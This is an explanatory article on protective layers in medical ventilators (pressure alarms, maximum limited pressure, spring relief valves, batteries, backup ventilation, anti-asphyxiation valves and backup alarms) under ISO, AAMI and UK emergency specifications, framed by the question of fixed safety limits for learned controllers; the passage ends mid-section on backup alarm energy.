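# Fail-Safe Layers in Medical Ventilators and Fixed Safety Limits for Learned Controllers

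## What does a ventilator do, and why is switching it off not safe?

A mechanical ventilator moves gas in and out of the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Modern ventilators use positive pressure, pushing gas in through a tube in the windpipe, whereas ordinary breathing draws air in by lowering the pressure inside the chest. Intensive care began when the Copenhagen anaesthesiologist Bjørn Ibsen used this technique to keep polio patients alive (ter Horst, Rimensberger and Kneyber, *What every paediatrician needs to know about mechanical ventilation*, 2024). The current International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard, *Medical electrical equipment* (2023), classes critical care ventilators as life-sustaining.

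Engineers design ventilators expecting parts to fail, so they surround the breathing control with simpler protective layers. The same approach might work for controllers trained on data. That depends on what the layers do and the conditions they rely on, both of which follow from the mechanics of a breath.

### One breath from start to end

A clinician sets how often the machine delivers a breath and the ratio of time spent breathing in to time spent breathing out. At 20 breaths a minute, each breath lasts 3 seconds, and a ratio of 1:2 gives 1 second in and 2 seconds out. Kitware, a software company that simulates ventilators for medical training, describes the cycle in its *Mechanical Ventilator Methodology* as two phases, each with a condition that ends it. Inspiration starts when a timer runs out or a sensor detects the patient's own effort. The machine then drives gas towards a target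 pressure or flow until it reaches a set time, volume, pressure or flow. A short pause may follow. When the expiratory valve opens, the stretched lungs and chest wall recoil and push the gas out without help. The machine keeps some pressure in the lungs, called positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), to stop the air sacs (alveoli) from collapsing between breaths.

One relation ties these quantities together for a patient who makes no effort:

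**pressure = volume / compliance + resistance × flow + PEEP**

Pressure here means pressure at the airway opening, in centimetres of water (1 cmH2O is about 98 pascals). Volume is the gas delivered so far in this breath; by the end of inspiration it equals the tidal volume. Compliance is how much the lungs and chest wall expand per unit of pressure, so a stiff lung has a low compliance. Resistance is the pressure needed per unit of flow through the tube and airways. *Bedside ventilatory settings guided by respiratory mechanics in acute respiratory distress syndrome* (Chiumello, Coppola and colleagues, 2025) gives typical values for intubated adults of 50 to 80 mL/cmH2O for compliance and 5 to 10 cmH2O per litre per second for resistance.

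The UK government's *Specification for Rapidly Manufactured Ventilator System (RMVS)* (2020) set out what emergency ventilators had to achieve during the COVID-19 pandemic. One of its artificial lungs has a compliance of 50 mL/cmH2O and a resistance of 5 cmH2O per L/s, and the ventilator must deliver 500 mL to it above a PEEP of 5 cmH2O. Spread evenly over 1 second, that is a flow of 0.5 L/s. When the flow starts, the pressure jumps from 5 to 7.5 cmH2O, because overcoming the resistance takes 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 cmH2O. The pressure reaches 12.5 cmH2O halfway through, with 250 mL delivered, and 500/50 + 2.5 + 5 = 17.5 cmH2O at the end. If the ventilator then pauses with its valves shut, flow stops, the resistive 2.5 cmH2O disappears and the pressure settles at 15 cmH2O. This is called the plateau pressure, and it is a better guide than the peak to the pressure in the alveoli. A kinked tube or a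 plug of mucus raises the peak pressure but does not change the plateau.

The same specification also calls for stiffer test lungs. With stiffer lungs, it is difficult for the clinician to choose whether to fix the volume and let the pressure vary, or fix the pressure and let the volume vary.

| Compliance (mL/cmH2O) | Peak pressure needed for 500 mL (cmH2O) | Volume delivered at a plateau of 15 cmH2O (mL) |
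|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.5 | 500 |
| 20 | 32.5 | 200 |
| 10 | 57.5 | 100 |

(PEEP is 5 cmH2O throughout, and in the middle column resistance is 5 and flow 0.5 litres per second.)

The machine is the same in the first row and the last. As a lung stiffens, the pressure rises if the ventilator delivers a fixed volume, and the lung receives less gas if the ventilator applies a fixed pressure. Many ventilators offer hybrid modes that aim for a set volume at the lowest pressure that will deliver it, but in every mode a stiffer lung needs more pressure to receive the same volume.

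The equation is a simplification. A patient who is breathing adds muscle pressure, which the airway sensor does not measure directly. Resistance also rises with flow. *Continuous monitoring of endotracheal tube obstructions* models it in intubated patients as k(1 + 4 × flow), with flow in litres per second, so doubling the flow from 0.5 to 1 more than triples the resistive pressure. The equation is still good enough to show where the danger lies on each side.

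### Too much and too little

Excess pressure injures lungs (barotrauma), and so does excess stretch (volutrauma). Much of what researchers know about how quickly this injury develops comes from rats. *Role of cardiopulmonary interactions in development of ventilator-induced lung injury* (Shah and Katira, 2023) reviews a 1974 experiment in which Webb and Tierney ventilated rats at several peak pressures. Animals at 14 or 30 cmH2O kept stable gas exchange for an hour. At 45 cmH2O with no PEEP, every animal died within 30 minutes, its lungs heavy with fluid. Later work on the same model found that blood vessels in the lung leaked within 5 minutes and that fluid filled the alveoli at about 20 minutes.

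Peak pressure alone did not determine which animals lived. Another group of rats had the same 45 cmH2O peak but a PEEP of 10 cmH2O, and their alveoli did not flood substantially. Their breaths were smaller, and their lungs did not collapse and reopen with each one.

In people the harm is usually slower and harder to see. The ARDS Network trial, published in 2000, compared tidal volumes of 6 and 12 mL per kilogram of predicted body weight in adults with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe inflammation that leaves much of the lung airless. For someone with a predicted weight of 70 kg, those volumes are 420 and 840 mL. Fewer patients died with the smaller breaths. *Emerging concepts in ventilation-induced lung injury* notes that gross barotrauma, such as air leaking into the chest cavity, was about equally common in the two groups, at 10% and 11%, so visible ruptures cannot explain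 the extra deaths. The larger volume was the traditional setting, and the ventilators that delivered it were working as designed.

The opposite hazard is too little ventilation, which quickly becomes dangerous because the body stores little oxygen. *Non-Invasive Positive Pressure Ventilation for Pre-Oxygenation of Critically Ill Patients Before Intubation* (La Via, Cuttone and colleagues, 2025) puts the oxygen in a healthy adult's resting lungs at about 450 mL on room air, and consumption in the critically ill at 250 to 300 mL a minute. At that rate, 450 mL would last less than two minutes. Filling the lungs with pure oxygen beforehand raises the store to about 3,000 mL, and a healthy person can then go 8 to 10 minutes without a breath before oxygen levels become critical.

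Ventilated patients are rarely healthy. *Airway management in critically ill patients* (Russotto and Sorbello, 2025) defines the safe apnoea time as the time blood oxygen saturation takes to fall from 100% to 90% after breathing stops. Below 90%, saturation falls steeply. *Pre- and Apnoeic high flow oxygenation for RApid sequence intubation* gives an estimate of a little under 5 minutes for a moderately ill adult of normal size and 2.5 to 3 minutes for one weighing 127 kg.

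Badly injured lungs shorten the time further. Engström, Hedenstierna and Larsson (2010), in *Pharyngeal oxygen administration increases the time to serious desaturation at intubation*, washed out the lungs of eight anaesthetised piglets to make them prone to collapse, ventilated them on pure oxygen and then removed the breathing tube. Without further oxygen, saturation fell below 60% in a median of 103 seconds. Adults would last longer, since a 25 kg piglet stores little oxygen relative to how fast it uses it. But stored oxygen is still a poor safeguard for the patients who need it most. Taking away the ventilator takes away PEEP, and earlier work on pigs with washed-out lungs put the time constant of the resulting collapse at about 16 seconds, so the oxygen store shrinks while the body is drawing on it. Carbon dioxide is a separate problem. When the researchers ran oxygen into the throat,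 most of the animals stayed oxygenated for the full ten minutes, but the carbon dioxide in their blood nearly tripled.

Too little ventilation can thus become an emergency in two to five minutes. Extreme over-inflation causes harm on a similar timescale, at least in rats, while moderate over-inflation does so over a much longer course of treatment. Neither more nor less ventilation is therefore an obviously cautious choice for a designer.

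### When stopping is the hazard

A metal press or a circular saw is dangerous because of the energy it puts out. Cutting the power and braking the moving parts ends the danger, though some production is lost. An emergency-stop button makes sense on these machines because they are safe for everyone nearby once stopped, whatever caused the trouble.

A ventilator also delivers energy that can injure, but the patient needs it to stay alive. If drugs or disease have paralysed the patient's breathing muscles, switching it off starts the countdown described above. The people who write requirements for ventilators therefore treat the off switch as a source of risk. The UK government required an alarm if anyone switched the machine off while it was doing all the patient's breathing. The *Emergency Use Resuscitator Systems Design Guidance* (2020), from the Association for the Advancement of Medical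 Instrumentation (AAMI), lists accidental switching off as an alarm condition, along with loss of electricity and excessive airway pressure.

Stopping ventilation may itself cause harm. Shah and Katira describe experiments in which healthy rats received ordinary tidal volumes on a PEEP of 12 cmH2O. When the researchers released the pressure abruptly, the rats' oxygen levels fell and their lung vessels began to leak, most severely 5 to 10 minutes later. Gradual release prevented the leak. A single sudden deflation also increased lung water in pigs, but without the rise in left-heart pressure that had seemed to explain the injury in rats, so the mechanism is uncertain. It is also unclear how far these findings apply to patients, but they suggest that how a machine stops normal operation can matter as well as whether it does.

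A patient who can breathe unaided may come to no harm when the ventilator stops, and ISO does not class a ventilator as life-sustaining while it runs in a mode meant only for patients who do not depend on it. Whether stopping is safe depends on both the patient and the machine, and this can change within a day as sedation deepens or wears off.

Engineers call a design *fail-safe* if it responds to a serious fault by moving to a predetermined state of low hazard and staying there. A *fail-operational* design keeps delivering the function after a fault, perhaps in a reduced form. The press only needs to be fail-safe, but a ventilator needs to be fail-operational wherever designers can make it so, such as by adding a battery that takes over when the mains fails. The British specification also requires the machine to switch automatically to delivering every breath if a patient stops breathing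 in a mode that only assists breathing. It calls this "failsafe", although the safe response here is for the machine to take over more of the breathing.

Some faults leave the machine unable to ventilate. It then enters a fail-safe state in which ventilation may stop, an alarm sounds and, under AAMI's guidance, a path opens so the patient can breathe unaided. A paralysed patient cannot use that path, so the state is safe for them only if someone comes to ventilate them by hand. This is why British emergency ventilators had to carry the words "Manual Back Up Ventilation Must Be Available" in at least 50-point type. A nurse with a hand-squeezed bag can keep ventilating the patient after the machine fails, so the machine, nurse and bag together can still be fail-operational.

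### Faults, limits and fallbacks

IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, defines the failures a device must tolerate. *Functional safety*, a guide from Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, explains that a *single fault condition* exists when one means of reducing a risk is defective or one abnormal condition is present. The device must remain free of unacceptable risk in that condition throughout its expected service life. Examples include shorted insulation and a failed temperature sensor. If one fault causes others, the whole chain counts as one. If a fault can go unnoticed, the designer must assume that a second will eventually occur while the first is still present.

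AAMI defines a *protection device* as a part or function that shields the patient from hazardous output without any action by the operator. An alarm on its own does not qualify, because someone has to respond to it. Protective layers can be further divided into limits and fallbacks. A *limit* stops an output from going too high, as a spring-loaded relief valve does with pressure. A *fallback* keeps a needed function going when its main source stops. The battery and the hand-squeezed bag are both fallbacks, but the bag is not a protection device because it needs a person to operate it. A limit addresses only the first of the two hazards, too much output, and can cause the second, too little, if it vents gas that the patient needed.

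AAMI then requires that no single fault disable both the control of ventilation and the corresponding protection device. The rest of the design depends on this rule. If a pressure sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller keeps pushing air, and if the protective cut-off uses the same sensor, one fault has disabled both. AAMI also rules out any single fault that would let the control function and its monitoring or alarm fail together undetected. The guidance covered a simple device, a motor that squeezes a resuscitator bag, and to save time AAMI downgraded electromagnetic testing and formal usability work to recommendations. It kept the independence rule mandatory, which suggests that engineers consider it basic.

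Adding protection can make a device less safe. Johner Institute points out that two monitoring channels contain more parts that can break, and that when they disagree the device may not be able to tell which is right. If it often responds by shutting down, it can raise the risk to the patient. A false shutdown is a nuisance on a machine press, but on a ventilator it exposes the patient to a short loss of ventilation.

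In most ventilators, these layers surround a controller that follows rules written by an engineer and settings chosen by a clinician. A *learned controller* instead gets its behaviour from training on data. It might shape the pressure within each breath, or it might choose the settings themselves from measurements of the patient. ISO regards a ventilator as a physiologic closed-loop system only in the second case, when it adjusts therapy from a physiological variable. Nobody can check a learned controller line by line like a short set of rules, so it is natural to propose confining it to a *safety envelope*, a set of states or outputs within which it may act, and enforcing the boundary with a simple mechanism that involves no learning. For a ventilator, the envelope would need lower limits as well as upper ones. It would also rest on the same assumption as the hardware layers, that harm begins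 when something breaks or a measured quantity crosses a line. The ARDS Network patients given larger breaths give reason to doubt this assumption even where no learning is involved. Which of these hardware safety practices still work when the controller is learned?

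## How do pressure limits and spring-loaded valves stop over-inflation?

A ventilator can have four layers of protection against its tubing pressure rising higher than the clinician intended. The breathing control aims for a set pressure. If the pressure rises past that to an alarm limit, the machine sounds a warning and releases gas automatically. A protection device must also enforce a higher ceiling, called the *maximum limited pressure*, even after a fault. The last layer, on machines that have one, is a spring-loaded relief valve, a mechanical part that opens at a fixed pressure. The electronic layers can adapt to each patient's needs, but they rely on sensors, power and usually software. A spring valve needs none of these, but its setting has to be high enough for every patient the machine will treat.

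The 2020 edition of ISO's standard for critical care ventilators gave detailed figures for these layers. A new edition replaced it in November 2023, and its foreword lists the maximum limited pressure and the high-pressure alarm among the requirements ISO "clarified". The foreword to ISO's June 2023 standard for home ventilators lists the same two clarifications. Neither foreword gives new numbers, and both list added requirements separately, which suggests that the basic scheme remains. Some of the 2020 figures may still have changed, so a manufacturer has to work from the 2023 clauses.

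### Set pressure and the alarm limit

In a pressure-controlled breath, the ventilator's ordinary breathing control measures the airway pressure and adjusts the flow to keep it on target. A volume-controlled breath has no set pressure, so the machine needs a separate pressure limit. The UK government accepted volume control in its emergency ventilators only if the clinician could set this limit, over a range of at least 15 to 40 cmH2O. It also limited the plateau pressure to 35 cmH2O by default. Designers could offer up to 70 cmH2O for exceptional cases, provided the user had to take a deliberate step to reach it.

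All of this depends on knowing the pressure at the patient's end of the tubing. ISO lets designers put the sensor anywhere in the breathing circuit, as long as the displayed value refers to the point where the circuit joins the patient's airway tube. Some ventilators sample the pressure there through a narrow tube. Others measure it at the machine and correct for the pressure that the flow uses up on the way:

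**airway pressure = pressure at the machine's outlet − flow × resistance of the inspiratory tube**

The ventilator applies a similar correction, with a plus sign, on the expiratory side and averages the two estimates. The permitted error is 2 cmH2O plus 4% of the reading, so when the display shows 40 cmH2O, the actual pressure can be anywhere from about 36 to 44 cmH2O.

Clinicians normally set the high-pressure alarm limit to the highest peak pressure they consider safe for the patient. Within 200 milliseconds of the pressure reaching that limit, the ventilator must register the alarm condition and act to stop the pressure rising and start lowering it, usually by ending the inspiration and opening the expiratory valve. It must then return the pressure to PEEP or atmospheric pressure within two breaths or 15 seconds, whichever is shorter.

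ISO allows two breaths for the pressure to fall because the expiratory path may be blocked, for example by a nebulised drug clogging the filter. Shutting off the gas supply then stops the pressure rising, but the gas already in the lungs cannot leave. If the pressure has not fallen close to PEEP after one breath, that is evidence of a blockage, and the ventilator should open another path, typically a safety valve on the inspiratory side. The lungs may then need one more breath to empty. Adults rarely breathe more slowly than 10 times a minute, at which rate two breaths take 12 seconds. The 15-second cap covers patients whose ventilator is set to a much slower rate. Without it, two breaths at 4 a minute would allow 30 seconds of raised pressure, which can impede the return of blood to the heart and lower the patient's blood pressure.

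Some pressure rises are not caused by over-inflation and need a different response. When a patient coughs, the extra gas comes from the patient's lungs and leaves by the normal route, so ISO sees no clinical reason to open a relief valve and recommends that coughs not set off the alarm. A kinked inspiratory tube raises the pressure at the machine while the patient gets too little gas, and a ventilator with no sensing line at the patient's end may not be able to distinguish this from over-inflation.

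The alarm limit also protects the patient only if someone has set it sensibly. After reports of harm from badly chosen limits, ISO required a deliberate sequence of actions to set a limit above 60 cmH2O, or more than 20 cmH2O above the operator's set pressure, whichever is lower. In its guidance for emergency devices, AAMI asked for confirmation above 40 cmH2O.

### The ceiling above the alarm

A fault in the control system can also disable the alarm's automatic release, for example if the same software runs both. ISO therefore requires a protection device that keeps the airway pressure from exceeding the maximum limited pressure, both in normal use and in a single fault condition. This maximum is either 20 hPa above the alarm limit or 125 hPa, whichever is lower. ISO treats these values as 20 and 125 cmH2O. An alarm limit of 30 cmH2O therefore gives a maximum of 50 cmH2O. The fixed maximum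 of 125 cmH2O applies only when the alarm limit is above 105 cmH2O.

A pressure of 125 cmH2O inside the lungs would be dangerous. ISO acknowledges that this limit does not protect the lungs, and notes that protective treatment aims to keep lung pressure below about 28 cmH2O. The limit is so high because pressure at the airway opening can greatly exceed pressure in the alveoli. For example, one of the British test settings has a resistance of 50 cmH2O per litre per second, ten times the lowest setting. At a flow of 1 litre per second, overcoming that resistance takes 50 cmH2O. Delivering 500 mL to a lung with a compliance of 50 mL/cmH2O adds 10 cmH2O, and PEEP adds 5. The airway pressure therefore peaks at 65 cmH2O, while the alveolar pressure reaches only 15.

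Patients with acute severe asthma can have airways this narrow or narrower, and a few need more than 80 cmH2O at the airway opening. A low pressure limit for everyone would stop the ventilator from treating them. In the example above, the airway pressure jumps to 55 cmH2O as soon as the flow starts, so an alarm limit of 40 cmH2O would end the breath before the patient received any useful volume. The clinician could reduce the flow, but each breath in would then take longer and leave less time to breathe out.

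ISO's committees considered lowering the 125 cmH2O limit but found no data in incident databases showing that a lower general limit would make patients safer. These databases are weak evidence here because staff may not report slow lung injury as an equipment problem. The committees also had to consider asthma patients, so they kept the fixed limit and tied the ceiling to the alarm limit as well. Most patients therefore have a ceiling far below 125 cmH2O, and the few who need high pressures can still receive them.

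The 20 cmH2O margin allows for the limitations of the protection device. ISO explains that manufacturers commonly use actively controlled valves, which take time to open, so the pressure briefly overshoots. Gas flows through the open valve only if there is a pressure difference across it, so the pressure upstream stays somewhat raised. The pressure control also has a tolerance. The committees judged that 20 cmH2O would cover all three effects with current technology.

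### How a spring-loaded valve works

A relief valve is a disc that a spring holds against a ring-shaped seat. Gas from the breathing circuit pushes on one side of the disc, and the spring pushes on the other. The disc lifts when the force from the gas exceeds the force from the spring:

**pressure × seat area > spring force**

A valve seat 20 mm across has an area of π × (0.01 m)², or about 3.14 × 10⁻⁴ square metres. At 80 cmH2O, or about 7,850 pascals, the gas pushes on the valve with a force of about 2.5 newtons, roughly the weight of a 250-gram object. A spring compressed to push back with that force keeps the valve shut below 80 cmH2O and lets it open above that pressure.

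An electronic limiter needs a sensor to measure the pressure, a circuit or program to compare it with a stored value, and a powered actuator to open a valve. In a relief valve, a disc and spring do all of this, and the gas itself pushes the valve open. The valve therefore works during a power cut or a software crash, or when a sensor reading is wrong. It would work the same way if a learned controller had commanded the pressure, because it responds only to the force on the disc.

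The pressure rises slightly above 80 cmH2O when the valve opens, because lifting the disc compresses the spring further. In a rough calculation, gas driven by 80 cmH2O escapes at about 110 metres per second, so passing 1 litre per second through the gap under the disc takes a lift of about 0.23 mm, with a 40% allowance for losses. If each millimetre of lift adds 0.5 newtons to the spring force, the extra force is about 0.12 newtons and the pressure settles near 84 cmH2O. A longer, softer spring would reduce the excess, and a smaller seat would increase it. Friction and any filter or muffler on the outlet would raise the pressure further.

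A relief valve can also fail if its disc sticks to its seat or something covers the outlet. Either fault would be latent, because the valve stays shut in normal use and looks the same whether or not it can open. Even a working valve doesn't relieve pressures below its setting. If a clogged filter traps gas in the lungs at 60 cmH2O, a valve set to 80 cmH2O stays shut, and the patient depends on the alarm's automatic release to lower the pressure.

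### A flow valve that sticks open

Timing matters most when gas flows into the patient without control. ISO describes this as flow delivery that "fails open", and gives a broken pressure regulator, a broken flow valve and a software failure as possible causes. If the expiratory valve is shut, all the gas goes into the lungs. At a constant flow, the resistance term in the pressure equation stays the same, so only the growing volume raises the pressure:

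**rate of pressure rise = flow / compliance**

At a flow of 1 litre per second, the pressure in a stiff lung with a compliance of 10 mL/cmH2O rises by 1,000/10 = 100 cmH2O every second, compared with 20 cmH2O in a lung with a compliance of 50 mL/cmH2O. Suppose the alarm limit is 40 cmH2O, which makes the ceiling 60 cmH2O, and the machine also has a spring valve that opens at 80 cmH2O.

| | Compliance 10 mL/cmH2O | Compliance 50 mL/cmH2O |
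|---|---|---|
| Rate of pressure rise | 100 cmH2O per second | 20 cmH2O per second |
| Rise during a 200 ms delay | 20 cmH2O | 4 cmH2O |
| Time from alarm limit (40) to ceiling (60) | 0.2 seconds | 1 second |
| Time from alarm limit (40) to spring valve (80) | 0.4 seconds | 2 seconds |

In the stiff lung, the pressure reaches the ceiling just as the 200 milliseconds run out. This timing comes from the numbers chosen for the example and is not among ISO's reasons for the 20 cmH2O margin. At a higher flow, the pressure would reach the ceiling sooner. The UK government wanted emergency ventilators to cope with peak flows of up to 100 litres a minute, or about 1.7 litres per second. At that flow, the pressure in the stiff lung would rise from 40 to 60 cmH2O in 120 milliseconds, and by a total of 33 cmH2O in 200 milliseconds.

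A protection device that waited for the full alarm delay would then act too late. ISO's clause on the pressure ceiling contains no time allowance, so a designer has to work out the fastest pressure rise the machine could produce and make the device quick enough for it. If the device opens a powered valve, the valve's travel time adds to the response time. Another 50 milliseconds at a flow of 1 litre per second would raise the pressure in the stiff lung by another 5 cmH2O.

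Pressure rises more slowly in the more compliant lung, so the patient receives more gas before any pressure limit acts. With a PEEP of 5 and a resistance of 5 cmH2O per litre per second, the airway pressure starts at 10 cmH2O when the flow begins. In the stiff lung, it reaches the alarm limit of 40 after 0.3 seconds, when the lung has received 300 mL. In the compliant lung, it takes 1.5 seconds, and the lung receives 1.5 litres, nearly twice the larger tidal volume in the ARDS Network trial for a 70 kg patient. Real lungs stiffen as they fill, so the pressure would rise sooner than in this simple model, but a pressure limit is still a poor guard against excess volume. ISO separately requires critical care ventilators to have, or be used with, a monitor that raises an alarm when the patient breathes out too much gas.

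The breath timer may help before the pressure alarm does. If inspiration lasts 1 second, the expiratory valve opens after that second and lets the stuck flow escape. ISO expects this to control the risk in most such faults. If the flow is too large for the expiratory valve and the pressure stays above the alarm limit, the ventilator can also open a relief valve. But the timer and the expiratory valve are both part of normal control, so a software failure that leaves the flow running could stop them too.

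### The British valve and how testers checked it

The UK government's specification for emergency ventilators required a "mechanical failsafe valve" that opened at a fixed pressure of 80 cmH2O. The specification does not explain this choice, but it warns that teams would probably have to develop the software on an accelerated schedule and that the software could almost certainly cause serious injury or death without measures to control the risk. A valve without software is a sensible response to that problem.

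The first part of the pressure relief test checked the alarm and its automatic response. Testers set the ventilator to small breaths of 250 to 300 mL, or to an inspiratory pressure of 30 cmH2O, with the maximum pressure and alarm at 35 cmH2O. They then squeezed the artificial lung until the alarm sounded and the ventilator stopped inflating, and recorded the highest pressure. For the second part, they raised the pressure setting to 70 cmH2O, or to the machine's maximum if that was lower. They removed the artificial lung, blocked the patient's end of the tubing and confirmed that the alarm sounded and that the pressure did not exceed 80 cmH2O.

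With no lung attached, the tubing can take up very little gas. If it has a compliance of 2 mL/cmH2O, a flow of 0.5 litres per second raises the pressure by 250 cmH2O per second, so the ventilator must react quickly to pass the test. The test is a weaker check of the relief valve, because a ventilator whose control works properly can hold the pressure at 70 cmH2O and pass without the valve opening, even if the valve is stuck shut.

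The valve's opening pressure is also too close to the pass mark. A spring valve that begins to open at 80 cmH2O releases much gas only when the pressure rises slightly higher, as calculated above. A machine that relied on the valve during the test could therefore fail, even if the valve met the specification. Setting the valve to open at a slightly lower pressure would solve this, but would leave a smaller gap above the permitted setting of 70 cmH2O.

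To test the valve properly, testers would have to disable the pressure control and feed a known flow into the blocked circuit. ISO accepts a similar step elsewhere in its standard, noting that testers may need to modify a ventilator and switch off its PEEP control to check the high-PEEP alarm. Any other backup that normal control keeps from acting would also have to be tested with that control disabled.

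For machines that squeeze a resuscitator bag, AAMI kept the 200-millisecond limit on the alarm delay and required the device to stop the pressure rise, but did not name a mechanical relief valve. It also asked for an alarm if the pressure stayed positive and varied by less than 10 cmH2O for more than 15 seconds, which would catch a motor stuck with the bag squeezed. A squeezed bag holds a limited amount of gas, so a stuck motor is less dangerous than a flow valve stuck open on a high-pressure supply, though AAMI does not give this as its reason for not naming a relief valve.

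### A simple limit or a tight one

The British spring valve opens at 80 cmH2O, so it cannot enforce a ceiling of 60. It can meet ISO's rule only if the alarm limit is 60 or higher and the pressure does not overshoot. ISO says that the great majority of patients do not need an alarm limit above 60, so for most patients the valve would open at too high a pressure to serve as the protection device that ISO requires. For the few with an alarm limit well above 60, it would open below ISO's ceiling and vent gas from the asthma patients who need more than 80.

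No single spring setting suits every patient. A weaker spring that opened at 55 cmH2O would protect a patient whose ceiling is 60, with some room for overshoot. But in the earlier example of a patient with narrow airways, the pressure reached 55 cmH2O at the start of the breath and 65 at the end. The valve would vent gas throughout that breath, and the patient would receive too little.

A designer could add a knob that changes how far the spring is compressed. This keeps the valve mechanical and lets its opening pressure fit the patient, but a nurse or doctor has to turn the knob whenever the alarm limit changes. If they forget after lowering the alarm limit, the valve opens at too high a pressure, and if they forget after raising it, the valve may vent gas that the patient needs. Designers who want the opening pressure to follow the alarm limit automatically will usually choose a pressure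 sensor, a stored limit, logic to compare the two and a powered valve.

Each of those parts can fail in either direction. The limiter opens too late or never if the sensor reads too low, and it opens during a normal breath if the sensor reads too high, which costs the patient gas and perhaps PEEP. A tight limit makes false openings more likely because it is closer to normal working pressures. At an actual pressure of 60 cmH2O, the permitted measurement error is 4.4 cmH2O either way, more than a fifth of a 20 cmH2O margin. A valve set to 80 cmH2O rarely opens falsely in a patient whose breaths peak at 25 cmH2O.

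A ventilator can have both an electronic limiter, which enforces a pressure ceiling set for the patient, and a spring-loaded valve, which opens at 80 cmH2O if the electronics fail. In the stiff lung with the stuck flow, the lung still receives another 200 mL during the 0.2 seconds the pressure takes to rise from 60 to 80 cmH2O. If the electronic limiter has failed unnoticed, only the spring valve protects the patient, although the staff may believe the lower limit is in force.

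ISO sets the pressure ceiling, requires a protection device to hold it, and applies the same single-fault independence rule as AAMI. An actively controlled valve that meets these conditions is acceptable instead of a spring. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, puts control software in class C, its strictest safety class, if there is no independent safeguard outside the programmable electronics. A spring valve is always outside those electronics, but the designer of an electronic limiter has to show that it is independent of the controller, which is harder when the two share a sensor, a processor or a power supply. A spring valve still shares the gas path with the controller, so its position matters. If it sits on the expiratory side and a blockage cuts it off from the incoming gas, the pressure can keep rising even though the spring is working.

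## What keeps the patient breathing when the ventilator stops, and how have those fallbacks failed?

Pressure limits can't help a patient whose ventilator has stopped, so designers add fallbacks. A battery takes over when mains power fails. If the patient stops breathing in a mode that only assists breathing, the ventilator starts delivering the breaths itself. When the machine can no longer ventilate, a valve lets the patient draw in room air, an alarm with its own power supply sounds, and someone squeezes a resuscitator bag by hand. Regulators have recorded failures of batteries, backup alarms and even resuscitator bags. In several recalls, a part added for safety stopped the ventilator.

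### Battery power

A ventilator usually converts mains power to low-voltage direct current, and its battery connects to the same internal supply through an electronic switch. When the mains voltage drops too far, the battery supplies the current instead, and the blower and computer keep running. While the mains is on, a charger keeps the battery full.

The UK government asked for at least 20 minutes of battery power in its emergency ventilators. AAMI asked for an automatic switchover and at least 30 minutes from a full charge, with a warning at least 15 minutes before ventilation stops. It accepted an external backup supply because the aim is to keep the power on and staff informed. ISO's 2020 standard also requires 30 minutes but has two warnings, a medium-priority one at least 10 minutes before ventilation stops and a high-priority one at least 5 minutes before. With a battery that lasts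 exactly 30 minutes, staff would get a low-priority alarm at the switchover, a medium-priority one by minute 20 and a high-priority one by minute 25.

To time these warnings, the ventilator must estimate how much charge remains. This is harder with a worn battery, because it holds less charge and its voltage drops sooner under load. ISO therefore requires testers to age a new battery before they check the alarms. They run the ventilator on battery at its most demanding settings until the high-priority warning sounds, then recharge it, and do this ten times. If the ventilator is meant for moving patients around a hospital, they add another forty cycles. The manual must also give the running time for an aged battery. However, ten cycles may take only a few days, while many ventilator batteries stay fully charged for years, which ages them differently.

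*GE Healthcare recalls ventilator backup batteries due to failure risk* (American Hospital Association, 2022) reports a US recall of 4,222 backup batteries for the CARESCAPE R860 ventilator. The batteries could fail sooner than expected, which could stop ventilation if the machine was running on battery alone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the recall in Class I, its most serious category.

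A battery's own protection can also disable it. ResMed's *Urgent Field Safety Notification* (2017) describes a fuse in the Astral, a portable ventilator for homes and hospitals, that activated falsely and shut down the internal battery. In every report the company had received, at least one alarm, such as "Battery inoperable", sounded before the battery cut out, so carers had some chance to find another power source.

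Some ventilators also depend on piped hospital gas. If one gas supply fails, ISO requires the ventilator to keep working normally and raise an alarm.

### Breaths for a patient who stops breathing

Some patients start each breath themselves and need the ventilator only to boost it. If sedation or exhaustion stops them from starting breaths, a ventilator that only responds to their effort will deliver none.

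Backup ventilation uses a timer that restarts at every detected breath. If the timer runs out, typically after about 20 seconds, the ventilator sounds an alarm and begins timed breaths at preset settings. The delay is short compared with the two to five minutes in which a ventilated patient can run out of oxygen.

This fallback covers a change in the patient but not a breakdown of the machine, because it uses the same blower, valves, sensors and power as ordinary ventilation. It also relies on the sensor to detect breaths correctly, but water moving in the tubing can register as an effort to breathe, and each false detection restarts the timer. The ventilator delivers a boosted breath each time, which may keep the patient alive, but the alarm stays silent, so nobody learns that the patient has stopped breathing. The preset settings can also be wrong. A backup rate left over from a previous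 patient would go unnoticed until the timer ran out.

### A valve that lets in room air

If the ventilator stops completely, the anti-asphyxiation valve lets a patient who can still breathe draw room air into tubing that was built to carry gas from the machine. In a simple design, a light flap covers an opening to the room, and gas pressure from the working ventilator holds it shut. When that pressure disappears, the patient's next breath in lowers the pressure inside the tubing and pulls the flap open.

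AAMI limits how hard the patient may have to work to breathe when the ventilator stops. For adult-sized breaths, the pressure drop must not exceed 6 cmH2O at a flow of 30 litres a minute, in either direction and with all recommended accessories attached. For devices that deliver 300 mL or less, the same limit applies at 15 litres a minute. ISO also requires that the emergency intake port be designed to prevent obstruction and have no connector that staff can reach, presumably so that nobody attaches anything to it.

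A sick patient may struggle to supply an extra 6 cmH2O. Suppose an intubated adult with a compliance of 50 mL/cmH2O and an airway resistance of 5 cmH2O per litre per second draws in 500 mL over one second, a flow of 30 litres a minute. The breathing muscles must supply 12.5 cmH2O, of which 10 stretches the lungs and 2.5 overcomes the airway resistance. The valve can add 6, which raises the effort by almost half. With stiff lungs of 20 mL/cmH2O, the same breath through the valve would take 33.5 cmH2O. The patient also loses PEEP and breathes room air, which is only 21% oxygen. For many patients the valve is therefore a stopgap until help comes.

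### An alarm with its own power

A ventilator's power-failure alarm needs its own small energy store, because an alarm that runs from the main supply goes silent when that supply fails. The Astral uses a supercapacitor, which holds less energy than a battery of the same size but tolerates far more charging cycles. According to Resmed's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2023), the supercapacitor should keep the alarm sounding for at least two minutes after the ventilator has lost all power.

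The energy that a capacitor releases as its voltage falls from V₁ to V₂ depends on its capacitance C:

**energy = ½ × C × (V₁² − V₂²)**

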